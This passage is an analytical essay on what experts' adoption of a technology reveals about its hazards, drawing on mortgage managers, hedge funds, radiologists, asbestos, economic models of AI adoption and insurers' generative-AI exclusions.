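### Mortgage managers and their own homes

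House prices in twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Banks had helped fuel the boom through securitisation, which means bundling home loans into securities and selling them to investors. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested the common assumption that the bankers had seen the crash coming by looking at what they did with their own homes. Even a manager who would sell bad mortgages to earn a bonus has good reason to avoid overpaying for her own house.

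"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" sampled 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. It used public records to compare their home purchases and sales from 2000 to 2010 with those of two other groups: 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders, and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property and were similar to the managers in age and location.

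The managers were no quicker to sell before the crash. In 2005, they bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of about 12 per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. Only the gap with the analysts was statistically significant, and it was wider in Southern California, where the boom and bust were more severe, than around New York.

The managers also lost money by trading. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's results with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned at the start of 2000. On this measure, the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Managers who worked for issuers of mortgage securities, the people the public most suspected of knowing the truth, did about six points worse than those who worked for investors.

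Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) called the premise of an earlier version of the study "somewhat flimsy". People buy houses to live in, and someone who expects prices to fall may still want a bigger one. This is a fair objection to reading much into any single purchase, but it has less force against the comparison of managers with analysts and lawyers, who like big houses too. The researchers also concentrated on second homes and upgrades, which are easier to postpone than a first home. In 2007–2009, the managers were also unusually quick to sell the homes they had bought during the boom. People who had foreseen the crash and bought anyway, to enjoy living there, would more likely have stayed.

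Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so some may have bet against housing elsewhere. The managers were also unlikely to be subprime borrowers, and their purchases do not show what they thought of the riskiest loans. But the results fit poorly with the idea that the managers as a group knew the whole market was in trouble.

A shared error is the more likely explanation. The managers worked with mortgage data every day and had their own money at stake, yet anyone who took their house purchases as a sign that the market was sound would have been badly misled. The study can't establish whether wishful thinking, groupthink or badly designed bonuses distorted their beliefs. Cheng and colleagues also allow that even a perfectly rational person might not have been able to identify the bubble from the information available at the time. In that case the managers made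 no mistake in reasoning, but their choices still gave no warning.

### Hedge funds that joined in knowingly

Experts can also see a danger and adopt anyway. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) studied how 53 hedge fund managers behaved during the internet boom. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients and institutions. The study focused on the Nasdaq stocks with the highest prices relative to sales, which were mostly technology companies. These stocks quadrupled in about two years, peaked in March 2000, and lost more than half of their gains by the end of that year.

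The managers' quarterly reports to the American financial regulator show that at the peak they had 31% of their stock holdings in this group, which made up 21% of the market. The reports leave out short positions, which are bets that a price will fall, so the managers might also have been betting against the same stocks. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked the funds' returns, which rose and fell with technology stocks, so any hidden bets did not cancel out the holdings.

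So far the hedge funds look much like the mortgage managers, but they differed in when they sold. Technology stocks peaked at different times, and the funds tended to reduce their holdings of each one around its own peak. Their share of a typical company, weighted by value, fell from 0.54% one quarter before the peak to 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter, and it kept falling afterwards. An investor who copied their technology holdings each quarter would have beaten similar stocks by about 4.5% over the following quarter. Copying their other holdings would have given no such advantage. Brunnermeier and Nagel conclude that the managers understood that technology stocks were overpriced. The data cover only twelve quarters, so luck may account for some of the result.

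In a model by Abreu and Brunnermeier, investors may buy an asset even though they believe it is overpriced. No single investor is big enough to burst the bubble, so anyone who expects the others to keep buying can profit by staying in for a while, as long as they sell before the rest.

Fund managers were formally free to avoid technology stocks, but doing so could lose them their clients and their business. Tiger Management, one of the largest firms in the sample, sold almost all its technology stocks in 1999. Clients then withdrew about a quarter of one fund's assets in the last three months of that year, and in March 2000, just as prices began to tumble, the firm announced that it was closing. Soros Fund Management had raised its technology share from less than 20% to about 60% in one quarter of 1999, and its main fund attracted new money. That fund lost clients when prices fell, but the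 firm survived.

The funds' large holdings were therefore no evidence to an onlooker that the stocks were safe to hold, even though the managers were skilled, well informed and exposed to losses. Their plans for selling would have been more revealing. Similarly, a company that adopts new software but keeps its old system running may be less confident than its adoption suggests. This kind of calculated risk makes sense only if people can get out before the harm arrives, as fund managers can by quickly selling their shares. It doesn't make sense for radiation exposure, because a dose can't be undone.

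### Radiologists and their own bodies

The first X-ray specialists met several of the conditions that are supposed to make adoption good evidence of safety. They understood the equipment better than almost anyone, they had chosen the work, and they were exposed to the rays along with their patients.

In *Early X-ray workers*, Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues (2015) estimated users' risk of eventually dying from radiation, using biographies of 404 radiation victims, membership lists of radiological societies and obituaries. The risk was up to 10–25% for people who began using X-rays in 1896 and 1–2% for those who started in the early 1900s. The number of medical users in the United States nevertheless rose from about 300 in 1900 to about 600 in 1903.

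A 1–2% risk of dying from a job is very high, but it is hard to notice from inside a small profession. If a radiologist had twenty colleagues who each faced that risk independently, there was a 67–82% chance that none of them would die from the work. Deaths could also come long after the radiologists had chosen the work.

Doll (2005), in *Mortality of British Radiologists*, describes how the precautions the profession introduced after 23 years of experience were enough to end acute injuries. It took much longer for anyone to realise that doses too small to cause immediate injury could still cause cancer. The precautions surely saved lives, but by ending the injuries they also removed the main warning that a radiologist might have noticed in time.

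British radiologists who entered the profession before 1921 had a significant excess of deaths from cancer, mainly skin cancer, pancreatic cancer and possibly leukaemia, according to the review *Potential biomarkers of chronic low-dose radiation exposure for nuclear medicine technologists*. Britain formed its first advisory committee on radiation protection in 1921. Protection remained far from complete, and American radiologists who registered between 1920 and 1939 had raised death rates from leukaemia and lymphoma.

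The harm was much harder to find among British radiologists who registered after 1920. *100 years of observation on British radiologists* (2001) followed them until the start of 1997 and compared their death rates with those of all doctors, who have similar incomes and medical knowledge. Overall, they had 4% more cancer deaths than expected, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the risk rose with time since registration, and those who had registered more than 40 years earlier had 41% more cancer deaths than expected.

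That is about seven deaths for every five expected. A radiologist could not have noticed the difference from colleagues' deaths, since doctors in every specialty die of cancer. An earlier follow-up had found that radiologists were less likely than other male doctors to die of causes other than cancer, so the profession probably looked healthy to its members. Researchers could measure the excess only because they had traced almost everyone for decades. They lost track of only 27 of the 2,698 men in *Mortality of British Radiologists*.

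Even a formal study can end too soon to detect a hazard. Another study in the same review followed men the US Army had trained as X-ray technologists during World War II. It found no increase in cancer by 1974, but most of the men had not yet reached the ages when cancer is most common.

### Doctors who smoked

Doctors can be skilled at treating lung cancer without knowing what causes it. The disease usually appears decades after someone starts smoking, most smokers never get it, and a doctor who sees a handful of cases has no group of non-smokers to compare them with. Many British doctors smoked in the middle of the twentieth century, and a patient might reasonably have found that reassuring, because doctors knew how lungs worked and treated people who were dying of lung cancer.

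In 1951 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill asked British doctors about their smoking and began to track their deaths. The bibliography in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* lists the resulting reports, including one on mortality and smoking in 1954, one on lung cancer in 1956, and one on ten years of observation in 1964. As the evidence accumulated, doctors gave up smoking faster than the public did. Their quitting was good evidence of danger for anyone who did not read medical journals, although their earlier smoking had been almost worthless as evidence of safety.

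Pharmacists and doctors who quit smoking were acting on published evidence. Early radiologists protected themselves from burns because the burns appeared soon enough for them to make the connection with the machine. Experts' choices seem to track a hazard mainly when the harm appears quickly or someone has already done the research. Otherwise, skill in using a technology does little to reveal its hazards.

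This limits what a risk assessor can learn from adoption. If the evidence is already in print, she can read it herself, and she learns little more from the experts' behaviour than that they find it convincing. Their choices are most useful for hazards that regular users notice quickly but nobody has yet written up, such as a machine jamming dangerously in cold weather.

Quick feedback can also be about the wrong thing. Every year of rising prices seemed to confirm that the mortgage managers had been right to buy, but those prices reflected the boom so far and didn't show how it would end.

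### Generalising from what an AI gets right

Users of an AI system can often see within seconds whether an answer is any good. But to decide what else to trust it with, they have to generalise from the tasks they have seen. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people do this as if the AI were another person, assuming that what is hard for people is hard for an AI. As a result, they are too impressed when it solves a hard problem and too alarmed when it fails at an easy one.

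Their first experiment used 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of them correctly, against 67% for the average person, but its success had no significant relation to how difficult people found a problem. Participants earned money for accurately predicting the performance of either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person. Those predicting ChatGPT's performance expected it to do worse on problems that people found hard. Their predictions fell with human difficulty about half as steeply as predictions about a person did, though accurate predictions would hardly have fallen at all. After seeing one result, participants also raised their estimates more for a success on a hard problem and lowered them more for a failure on an easy one.

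A second experiment tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and after each choice they saw whether the one they had picked succeeded. People got 78% of the easy problems right but only 23% of the hard ones, while the AI got 66% of both right. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, which gives an average success rate of 72%, compared with 66% from using the AI for everything. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything. When the experimenters presented it as a plain "black box", only 15% did, and the share who chose the best policy rose from 55% to 73%.

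ChatGPT 3.5 is now an old model, and current systems have a different pattern of errors. The finding about people may well still hold, because users of any system whose strengths differ from a person's have to make the same kind of inference. Most of the participants weren't experts, but Dreyfuss and Raux cite evidence that training does not solve the problem. In one study they describe, access to GPT-4 made highly trained consultants less productive when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. In another, radiologists who received high-quality AI predictions became no more accurate, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight. Programmers have also misjudged how much AI speeds up their own work.

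These studies concern performance, which users can at least partly observe. A user who overestimates an AI after watching it solve hard problems is likely to be even worse at judging hazards she can't observe, such as whether it will leak her password.

People can also reject an AI for poor reasons. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real exchanges with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Every answer the parents saw was useless, but one group saw mistakes that a person might have made, while the other saw stranger ones. If someone asked which car seat to buy, for example, explaining where to install the seat would be an understandable mistake, and recommending baby food would be a strange one. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second. Most of Dewey's answers to real users were very helpful.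 Refusal is therefore a less reliable warning when people are reacting to how odd an AI's mistakes look. An assessor who hears that experts have stopped using a system should find out which failures put them off.

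## What does adoption show when someone else bears the harm?

A farmer is considering a pesticide that would raise her profit by £10,000 a year. The spray would drift and kill £50,000 worth of her neighbours' bees each year. If nobody can make her pay for the bees, she gains £10,000 by spraying and loses nothing, so she sprays. She would also spray if the pesticide did the bees no harm. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and an onlooker can learn nothing from her choice about the harm to the bees.

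Her choice becomes informative once she bears part of the harm, perhaps because the neighbours can sue or because she cares about them. If she bears a share *s*, she sprays only when *s* times the harm is less than £10,000. An onlooker who is sure she understands the hazard can then infer from her spraying that the harm is below £10,000 divided by *s*. That limit is £10,000 if she bears all of the harm and £100,000 if she bears a tenth, so with a tenth she would spray despite the dead bees. If she bears none, her spraying sets no upper limit.

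Competition can make adoption uninformative even when adopters bear all the harm themselves. For example, suppose two parcel companies could each install a faster sorting machine that sometimes injures a worker, and compensation costs its owner 4 a year. If only one company installs it, that company takes business worth 10 from the other and ends up 6 ahead. If both install it, neither wins any business and both are 4 worse off than before. Each company does better by installing the machine whatever the other does, since it gains 6 instead of nothing if the other doesn't install it and loses 4 instead of 10 if the other does. So both install a machine that they know is not worth its cost, and an onlooker who sees the whole industry using it might conclude that it is. A company that doesn't install the machine may also go out of business, which leaves only adopters to observe. Employees can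 face similar pressure, most directly when their employer requires them to use AI.

### Waiting for a hazard to show itself

The farmer knows what her pesticide does, but often nobody knows yet how much harm a new technology will do to others, and society learns this over time. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of how quickly to adopt such a technology, with generative AI as its main example.

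In the model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a probability μ of leading to a "disaster", in which it turns out to have many harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant average rate λ per year. Every sector using the technology then suffers damage, and each has a probability η of being unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities, since a system that writes better prose can also write better disinformation.

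Society learns only by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, and by Bayes' rule the odds fall like this:

*odds after t years = odds at the start × e^(−λt)*

If the initial probability of a disaster is 20% and a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive (λ = 0.05), the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40. These figures would be the same if nobody had adopted the technology, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the speed of learning does not depend on use.

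A planner who cares about everyone should switch a sector to the new technology when:

*extra output this year > μ × λ × η × (lasting loss if the sector is stuck)*

The lasting loss includes the damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. Sectors differ in how much damage they would suffer, so they should switch at different times. The least hazardous sectors go first, and the others follow as μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows. If they all switched at once and the disaster came, many would be unable to go back. The best path is therefore gradual, and it typically starts slowly and speeds up only when society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

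Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 draft works through an example with the 20% and 20-year figures above. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 4% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

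A better technology can spread more slowly because switching a year earlier brings one extra year of benefit, whereas getting stuck with it does permanent damage. Faster growth raises the value of the distant future far more than it raises next year's output. A permanent loss that starts at £1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of about £71 if growth is 2.6%, and £500 if it is 3.8%.

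Faster growth delays the switch in hazardous sectors but brings it forward in the least hazardous one, a difference the headline figures don't show. When I solve for individual sectors, the least hazardous should switch after about 18 years in the slow-growth case and about 9 in the fast one.

 

The result also holds only if the damage would be large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth justifies more adoption, because the technology would be worth using even after a disaster. The delay in the fast-growth case is also long in large part because the growth rate is just below the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about conclusions that depend on their assumptions.

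Private firms in the model follow the same rule as the planner but count only the damage they will have to pay for, so they switch too early. In one illustration, firms count a smaller share of the damage as it grows, and damage of five times a firm's output counts as only about 2.2 times. With those numbers, the most hazardous sector switches about 13 years too early in the slow-growth case and nearly 19 years too early in the fast-growth case. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to adopt.

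These firms and the planner hold the same beliefs about the probability of a disaster, yet the firms adopt years earlier. The difference in timing comes entirely from who bears the harm, so an assessor would be mistaken to read the firms' early adoption as a sign of confidence in the technology's safety.

### Learning by using

Some harms may appear only if people use the technology. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) changed the assumption about learning and reached a different conclusion.

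Gans considers two periods. If the technology is harmful, the probability that the harm comes to light during the first period equals the level of adoption, from 0 for no use to 1 for full use. Finding no harm in that period therefore has a likelihood ratio (harmful versus safe) of 1 minus the level of adoption. If the initial probability of harm is 20%, finding no harm lowers it to about 11% at half adoption and about 2% at 90% adoption. With no adoption, it stays at 20%.

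Suppose, using the farmer's numbers, that full use brings society a benefit of 10 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 50. The regulator values the second period at 90% of the first. If she could learn nothing, she would allow the technology only when the probability of harm was below 20%, where the expected damage equals the benefit.

Now suppose that probability is 30%. Full adoption does an expected net harm of 5 in the first period, but the regulator learns for certain whether the technology is harmful. If she can withdraw it, she keeps it only if it is safe, which adds an expected 6.3. The expected net gain is 1.3, so what she learns makes adoption worthwhile despite the expected harm at first. If she cannot withdraw it, the 30% chance that the harm will continue subtracts another 10.8, leaving an expected loss of 9.5.

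When adoption is irreversible, a limited trial can be the best choice. If the probability of harm is 15%, a regulator who can't learn anything would allow full use, but one who learns from use should start at about 73% of full use. If the probability is 22%, the regulator who can't learn would allow no use, but the one who learns should start at about 44% of full use. The table gives Gans's general results for the first period, compared with a world where nobody can learn.

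| How society learns about harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if the outlook is good, and faster if it is moderately bad |
| Without use, through tests or time | No change | Adopt more slowly if the outlook is good, with no change if it is bad |

When the outlook is good, meaning that the expected benefit exceeds the expected damage on present evidence, the two ways of learning lead to broadly similar advice. The regulator should go ahead if adoption is reversible and hold back somewhat if it is not. The advice conflicts when the outlook is moderately bad. If only use will reveal the harm, she should try the technology, fully if she can undo the decision and on a limited scale if she can't. If tests or time will reveal it anyway, she should wait. Reversibility matters just as much in Acemoglu and Lensman's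 condition, where setting η to zero removes the expected loss and therefore the reason to delay.

Which assumption is more realistic depends on the harm. Gans points out that laboratory testing works well for drugs and many physical products, but less well when the effects depend on how people change their behaviour. Laboratory tests can't fully show what AI will do to schools, yet Acemoglu and Lensman use schools as their example of irreversibility, because it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary education even if they turn out to harm learning. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, describes learning as the reason to pause. A pause loses most of its value if nobody uses the time to learn.

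Gans's case for speed also requires the harm to come to light. Suppose that even full use had only a one-in-ten chance of revealing the harm, because it takes decades to appear or because nobody connects it with the technology. A period of full use with no sign of harm would then lower a 20% probability of harm only to about 18%. The early radiologists' experience was of this kind. When strangers bear the harm, somebody also has to collect their complaints, and the adopters have little reason to do so.

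In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between releasing an AI system immediately and restricting it to a trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They argue that a tax on expected harm is not enough, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what they believe.

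### What insurers refuse to cover

If the law makes the farmer liable for harm to the bees, she may want liability insurance. An insurer that expected to pay out £50,000 a year would charge more than that, and she would not pay it for a gain of £10,000. The insurer gets none of the extra crop, so it has no reason to overlook the harm to the bees. Its decision about cover can therefore be evidence of the harm that her decision leaves out. By 1918, for example, some North American life insurers were declining to cover asbestos workers.

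This works only for harm that leads to successful claims. If the neighbours cannot prove whose spray killed their bees, the insurer has as little reason to care as the farmer does.

American insurers recently gained an easy way to refuse AI risks. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard wording on which most of them base their general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages property. In January 2026, ISO introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. As Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains, the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes libel. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and another applies to products and completed work.

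In the most recent count, Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, found 4,078 state-level filing records for generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). There had been none in mid-2025. W. R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG, all large insurers, had filed by April (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

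Despite that headline, the count is of filings, not policies or insurers. An insurer that files in 40 states can create 40 records and may never use the form. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big "I", an association of insurance agents, calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool". In July, a Verisk vice president who had helped write the exclusions did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In September, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) still described a market with no clear standard.

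There are also fewer independent judgments behind the filings than there are filings. Seven insurers filed more than 60% of the generative AI exclusions in early 2026, according to data described by the Big "I", and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone filed almost 28%. The analysts who presented the data attributed the pattern to coordinated drafting and ISO's influence.

### Why an insurer might refuse a safe technology

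Insurers need to estimate losses to set a price, and they have little data on losses from AI. In *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, Sellers (2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI barely appear. That could mean these businesses cause little harm, or that the claims have not arrived yet. An insurer that cannot tell which is true may exclude the risk without believing it is high.

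Insurers also fear losses that arrive together. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If the claims are independent, it can expect about ten a year and will very rarely see more than twenty. If all the customers depend on the same AI system, there may instead be a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 claim at once. The average cost is the same, but a year in which everyone claims could bankrupt the insurer. If it refuses cover for this reason, its refusal is evidence about the worst case, which an assessor should take seriously, but it is only weak evidence about the harm in an ordinary year.

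An exclusion can also be a step towards selling the cover separately. Lyons recalls that insurers responded to hacking losses about twenty years ago by excluding them from ordinary policies while building a large market in cyber insurance. Something similar may be happening with AI. The law firm Fenwick notes in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that some insurers already offer explicit AI cover, though few customers have it so far, and that many cyber policies still cover attacks that use AI.

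Some insurance exclusions are too broad to reflect a judgment about any particular technology. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* quotes the definition in an exclusion that Berkley wrote for policies covering directors and professional errors. The definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. That would include spam filters, which Berkley probably doesn't consider dangerous.

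Some liability insurers have long excluded injuries from electromagnetic fields, including the radio waves that mobile phones emit, but a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that using a mobile phone probably does not cause brain cancer. The exclusions may still have made commercial sense, because a liability insurer usually has to pay for its customer's legal defence even when the claim fails. Insurers respond to the risk of lawsuits, which can be high for a safe product that frightens people and low for a harmful one whose victims never discover the cause.

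An insurer's refusal to cover a new technology is probably weak evidence of a hazard, because insurers may also refuse to cover safe technologies that are unfamiliar. Suppose, for illustration, that insurers would exclude a hazardous technology with probability 0.6 and a safe but unfamiliar one with probability 0.4. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and an exclusion raises a 20% chance of a hazard to about 27%. A refusal would count for more if the insurer had years of claims data, comparable to life insurers' death records, or if the insurer covered similar technologies with equally short histories. Prices would be even more informative, because an insurer that charges one customer twice as much as another for the same AI cover has made a specific judgment about what makes AI use dangerous.

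### Security teams that hold back

Corporate security teams also suffer when things go wrong, since they have to deal with the breach and often take the blame. Unlike most skilled users, they are experts in at least some of the hazards. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey published on October 13, 2026 by Flashpoint, a company that sells threat intelligence. In the survey, 25% of security teams were actively using AI agents for defence, 20% were running closed pilots, 35% were considering adoption within the next one to two years, and 20% had no plans to try them.

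"Reluctant" is a strong word for a group in which 80% were using, testing or considering the technology. Palmer gives no sample size, and the survey has no comparison group like the lawyers and stock analysts in the study of mortgage managers. If only a quarter of similar teams in accounting or logistics also used agents, the security teams' rate of use would not be evidence that security experts know anything special.

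Their reasons for holding back are also mixed. Some respondents had safety concerns, such as data leaks and agents that are "confidently wrong". Others mentioned cost and regulation, which could deter a team from adopting even a safe product. Half of the respondents expected their budgets to grow over the following year, so some of the teams now waiting may soon adopt without changing their minds about the hazards.

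The limits that teams place on agents reveal more about safety than the adoption rate does. Teams using or piloting agents gave them jobs such as retrieving information, ranking alerts and blocking suspicious internet addresses, but many were wary of letting them make decisions with larger effects on security operations. A wrongly ranked alert is usually easy to correct, whereas an agent that shuts down the wrong system may do damage before anyone can step in. If a team uses an agent every day to rank alerts but forbids it to shut down systems, its adoption is no evidence that the forbidden use is safe.

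## Why did informed users accept asbestos and leaded fuel?

The engineers who adopted asbestos and leaded petrol were competent, and most of their beliefs about how well the products worked were true. They knew much less about what asbestos dust does to lungs or what small amounts of lead do to children's brains. A few doctors and factory inspectors had begun to find out about these harms, and warned of them decades before use fell.

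### What engineers saw in asbestos

Asbestos is the trade name for a group of minerals that split into long, flexible fibres. The fibres resist heat and acids and insulate well, and mills can spin and weave them much like cotton. By 1930 British factories were making them into fire curtains, brake linings, cable coverings and roofing sheets. Contractors packed asbestos around boilers, pipes and ships' engines to keep heat in and save fuel.

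Fire authorities also had good reasons to want asbestos. In 1903 a fire at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago killed about 600 people. The safety curtain was supposed to be asbestos but contained a lot of wood pulp. In September 1934 more than 130 people died when the liner *Morro Castle* burned off the New Jersey coast, which gave shipbuilders another reason to line cabins with asbestos board.

An engineer could check asbestos's resistance to fire in an afternoon by holding a sample in a flame, but he could not check its effect on lungs that way. His own lungs were also seldom at much risk. Mill workers made the cloth, and workers called laggers cut and fitted the insulation, often in the cramped hull of a ship. Much of the harm was therefore external to the naval architect who specified asbestos, like the harm from the farmer's pesticide in the previous section.

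### The first warnings

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Under a microscope, its particles looked sharp and jagged, like broken glass. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about a patient who had died in 1900 with badly scarred lungs after years in an asbestos factory. The man had told him that ten people were working in the room when he started and he was the only one still alive. Murray had only the patient's word for this, and he thought better dust control had since made the disease less likely.

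Officials investigated asbestos but missed the hazard. The Home Office's factory inspectors surveyed the industry in 1910–11 and found no evidence of a serious risk to health. In 1912, animal experiments for the same department showed that inhaling the dust caused mild scarring.

Life insurers were more wary. *Mortality from Respiratory Diseases in Dusty Trades (Inorganic Dusts)* (Hoffman, 1918), a bulletin for the American government, reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally declined asbestos workers because of the "assumed" harm to their health. Hoffman knew the practice well as a statistician at the Prudential, a large life insurer. The word "assumed" suggests that the insurers were extrapolating from other dusty trades. They also refused flint workers, whose high death rate from lung disease was well documented. Their refusal was still some evidence of danger, because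 a life insurer loses money when its customers die young, while a shipyard that bought insulation lost very little when the workers who installed it died young.

### The 1930 survey

In February 1928 the factory inspectors learned of an asbestos worker in hospital with severe lung scarring and no sign of tuberculosis. They could also rule out the other usual causes, so they had to find out whether his case was a rare exception. Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, and Price, an engineering inspector, published the results in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (1930).

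About 2,200 people in Britain worked every day in pure or nearly pure asbestos dust. Merewether examined a sample of them and left out anyone whose earlier work in quarries, mines or other dusty places might have damaged their lungs. Of the remaining 363, 95 had fibrosis, or scarring of the lungs.

| Years in the industry | Workers examined | Workers with fibrosis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
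| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

The overall rate of 26% was too high for the whole industry, because Merewether had deliberately sought long-serving workers. Merewether and Price put the corrected figure at a little under one in eight. But the rates for long-serving workers may well be too low. Nearly everyone in the sample was at work on the day of the examination, so the survey missed people who had already left because they were ill.

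The table also helps explain how an experienced factory manager could see nothing wrong. The industry was growing fast, so at any time most of its workers were fairly new. Records for 775 workers at several factories show that 62% had been in the industry for less than five years, and Merewether found no definite cases in that group. Only 41 had been in the industry for 15 years or more.

Even workers with asbestosis often looked well. Lungs have a lot of spare capacity, so a worker noticed nothing until scarring had used it up. He then became short of breath during exertion, but he could easily blame that, or a cough, on something trivial. Many of the jobs took little physical effort, so he could carry on for years. His colleagues no longer saw him once he left, and his doctor might well attribute his death to tuberculosis.

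*Too Little, Too Late*, a history of the British asbestos regulations, adds that medical research on dust had concentrated on free silica, the mineral in flint and quartz. It also cites an official named Bridge, who said in 1928 that inspectors had been telling factories for years to enclose or ventilate dusty machines, and that this must have reduced the number of early cases. As with the early radiologists, partial precautions protected people but also left fewer cases to reveal the danger.

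Merewether and Price recommended dust control and regular medical examinations rather than a ban, and they expected these to greatly reduce the disease within about ten years. Britain introduced regulations in 1931, mainly for factories. Ozonoff points out that the 1930 report had also named shipbuilding and insulation work as hazardous, and that an American medical journal published the findings at the same time. American engineers could therefore have read about the danger in the year it was established.

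### Forty more years of growth

Some American companies had their own evidence. *An early study of pulmonary asbestosis among manufacturing workers* reconstructs a study of factory workers from 1932. Dust disease affected 327 of them, or 29%. Nearly two thirds of those 327 had also worked in other dusts, mostly coal, but the rest had worked only in asbestos. The original investigators seem to have thought asbestosis was milder than silicosis, the disease that silica causes. The study never appeared in a medical journal.

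Company letters disclosed in later lawsuits are evidence that asbestos manufacturers withheld findings deliberately, though a study can also go unpublished for innocent reasons. In October 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of the asbestos manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at its competitor Johns-Manville that the less said about asbestos, the better off they would be. A year later a group of companies agreed to pay for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on condition that they could decide what to publish. In 1943 the laboratory's director told them that mice exposed to asbestos had developed lung tumours. He didn't regard the experiment as conclusive, but the account published in 1951 didn't mention the tumours.

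Researchers proved that asbestos caused cancer by tracing workers for decades. In 1955 Richard Doll found that men who had spent at least 20 years in the dusty parts of a British asbestos factory died of lung cancer about ten times as often as other men. The factory's owners had tried to stop him publishing. In 1960 doctors in South Africa connected asbestos with mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen. Some of their patients had never worked with asbestos but had lived near the mines.

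The physician Irving Selikoff then studied the laggers. *Mortality Experiences of Asbestos Insulation Workers 1943-1968* (Selikoff, Hammond and Churg, 1970) explains that their union's records for New York and Newark listed 632 members at the end of 1942. The list included men who later retired, changed jobs or died, whom a shipyard manager would have lost track of. In their first results, published in 1964, Selikoff and his colleagues counted 45 deaths from cancer of the lung or its lining by the end of 1962. At the death rates of ordinary American men, there would have been about seven. Most of these laggers had worked in lighter and less constant dust than mill workers did.

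Asbestos use still kept rising. American consumption peaked in 1973 at about 800,000 tonnes, roughly four times the 1930 level, and world production grew until later in the decade. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Because mesothelioma usually takes 30 years or more to appear, people who worked with asbestos in the 1970s were still falling ill in the 2000s.

### Engine knock

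In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air before a spark lights it. Squeezing the mixture harder gets more work out of each litre of fuel, but ordinary petrol then burns in violent bursts that drivers hear as knocking. Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, wanted to stop the knock so carmakers could build more efficient engines. According to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he thought cars used only about 5% of the energy in their fuel.

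Kettering's team tried iodine, aniline and many other chemicals. In 1921 they found that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock at a concentration of about one-thirteenth of 1%, which made it forty or fifty times as effective as anything else they had tested. Kettering believed that engines built to use it could be at least 50% more efficient. Leaded petrol went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923.

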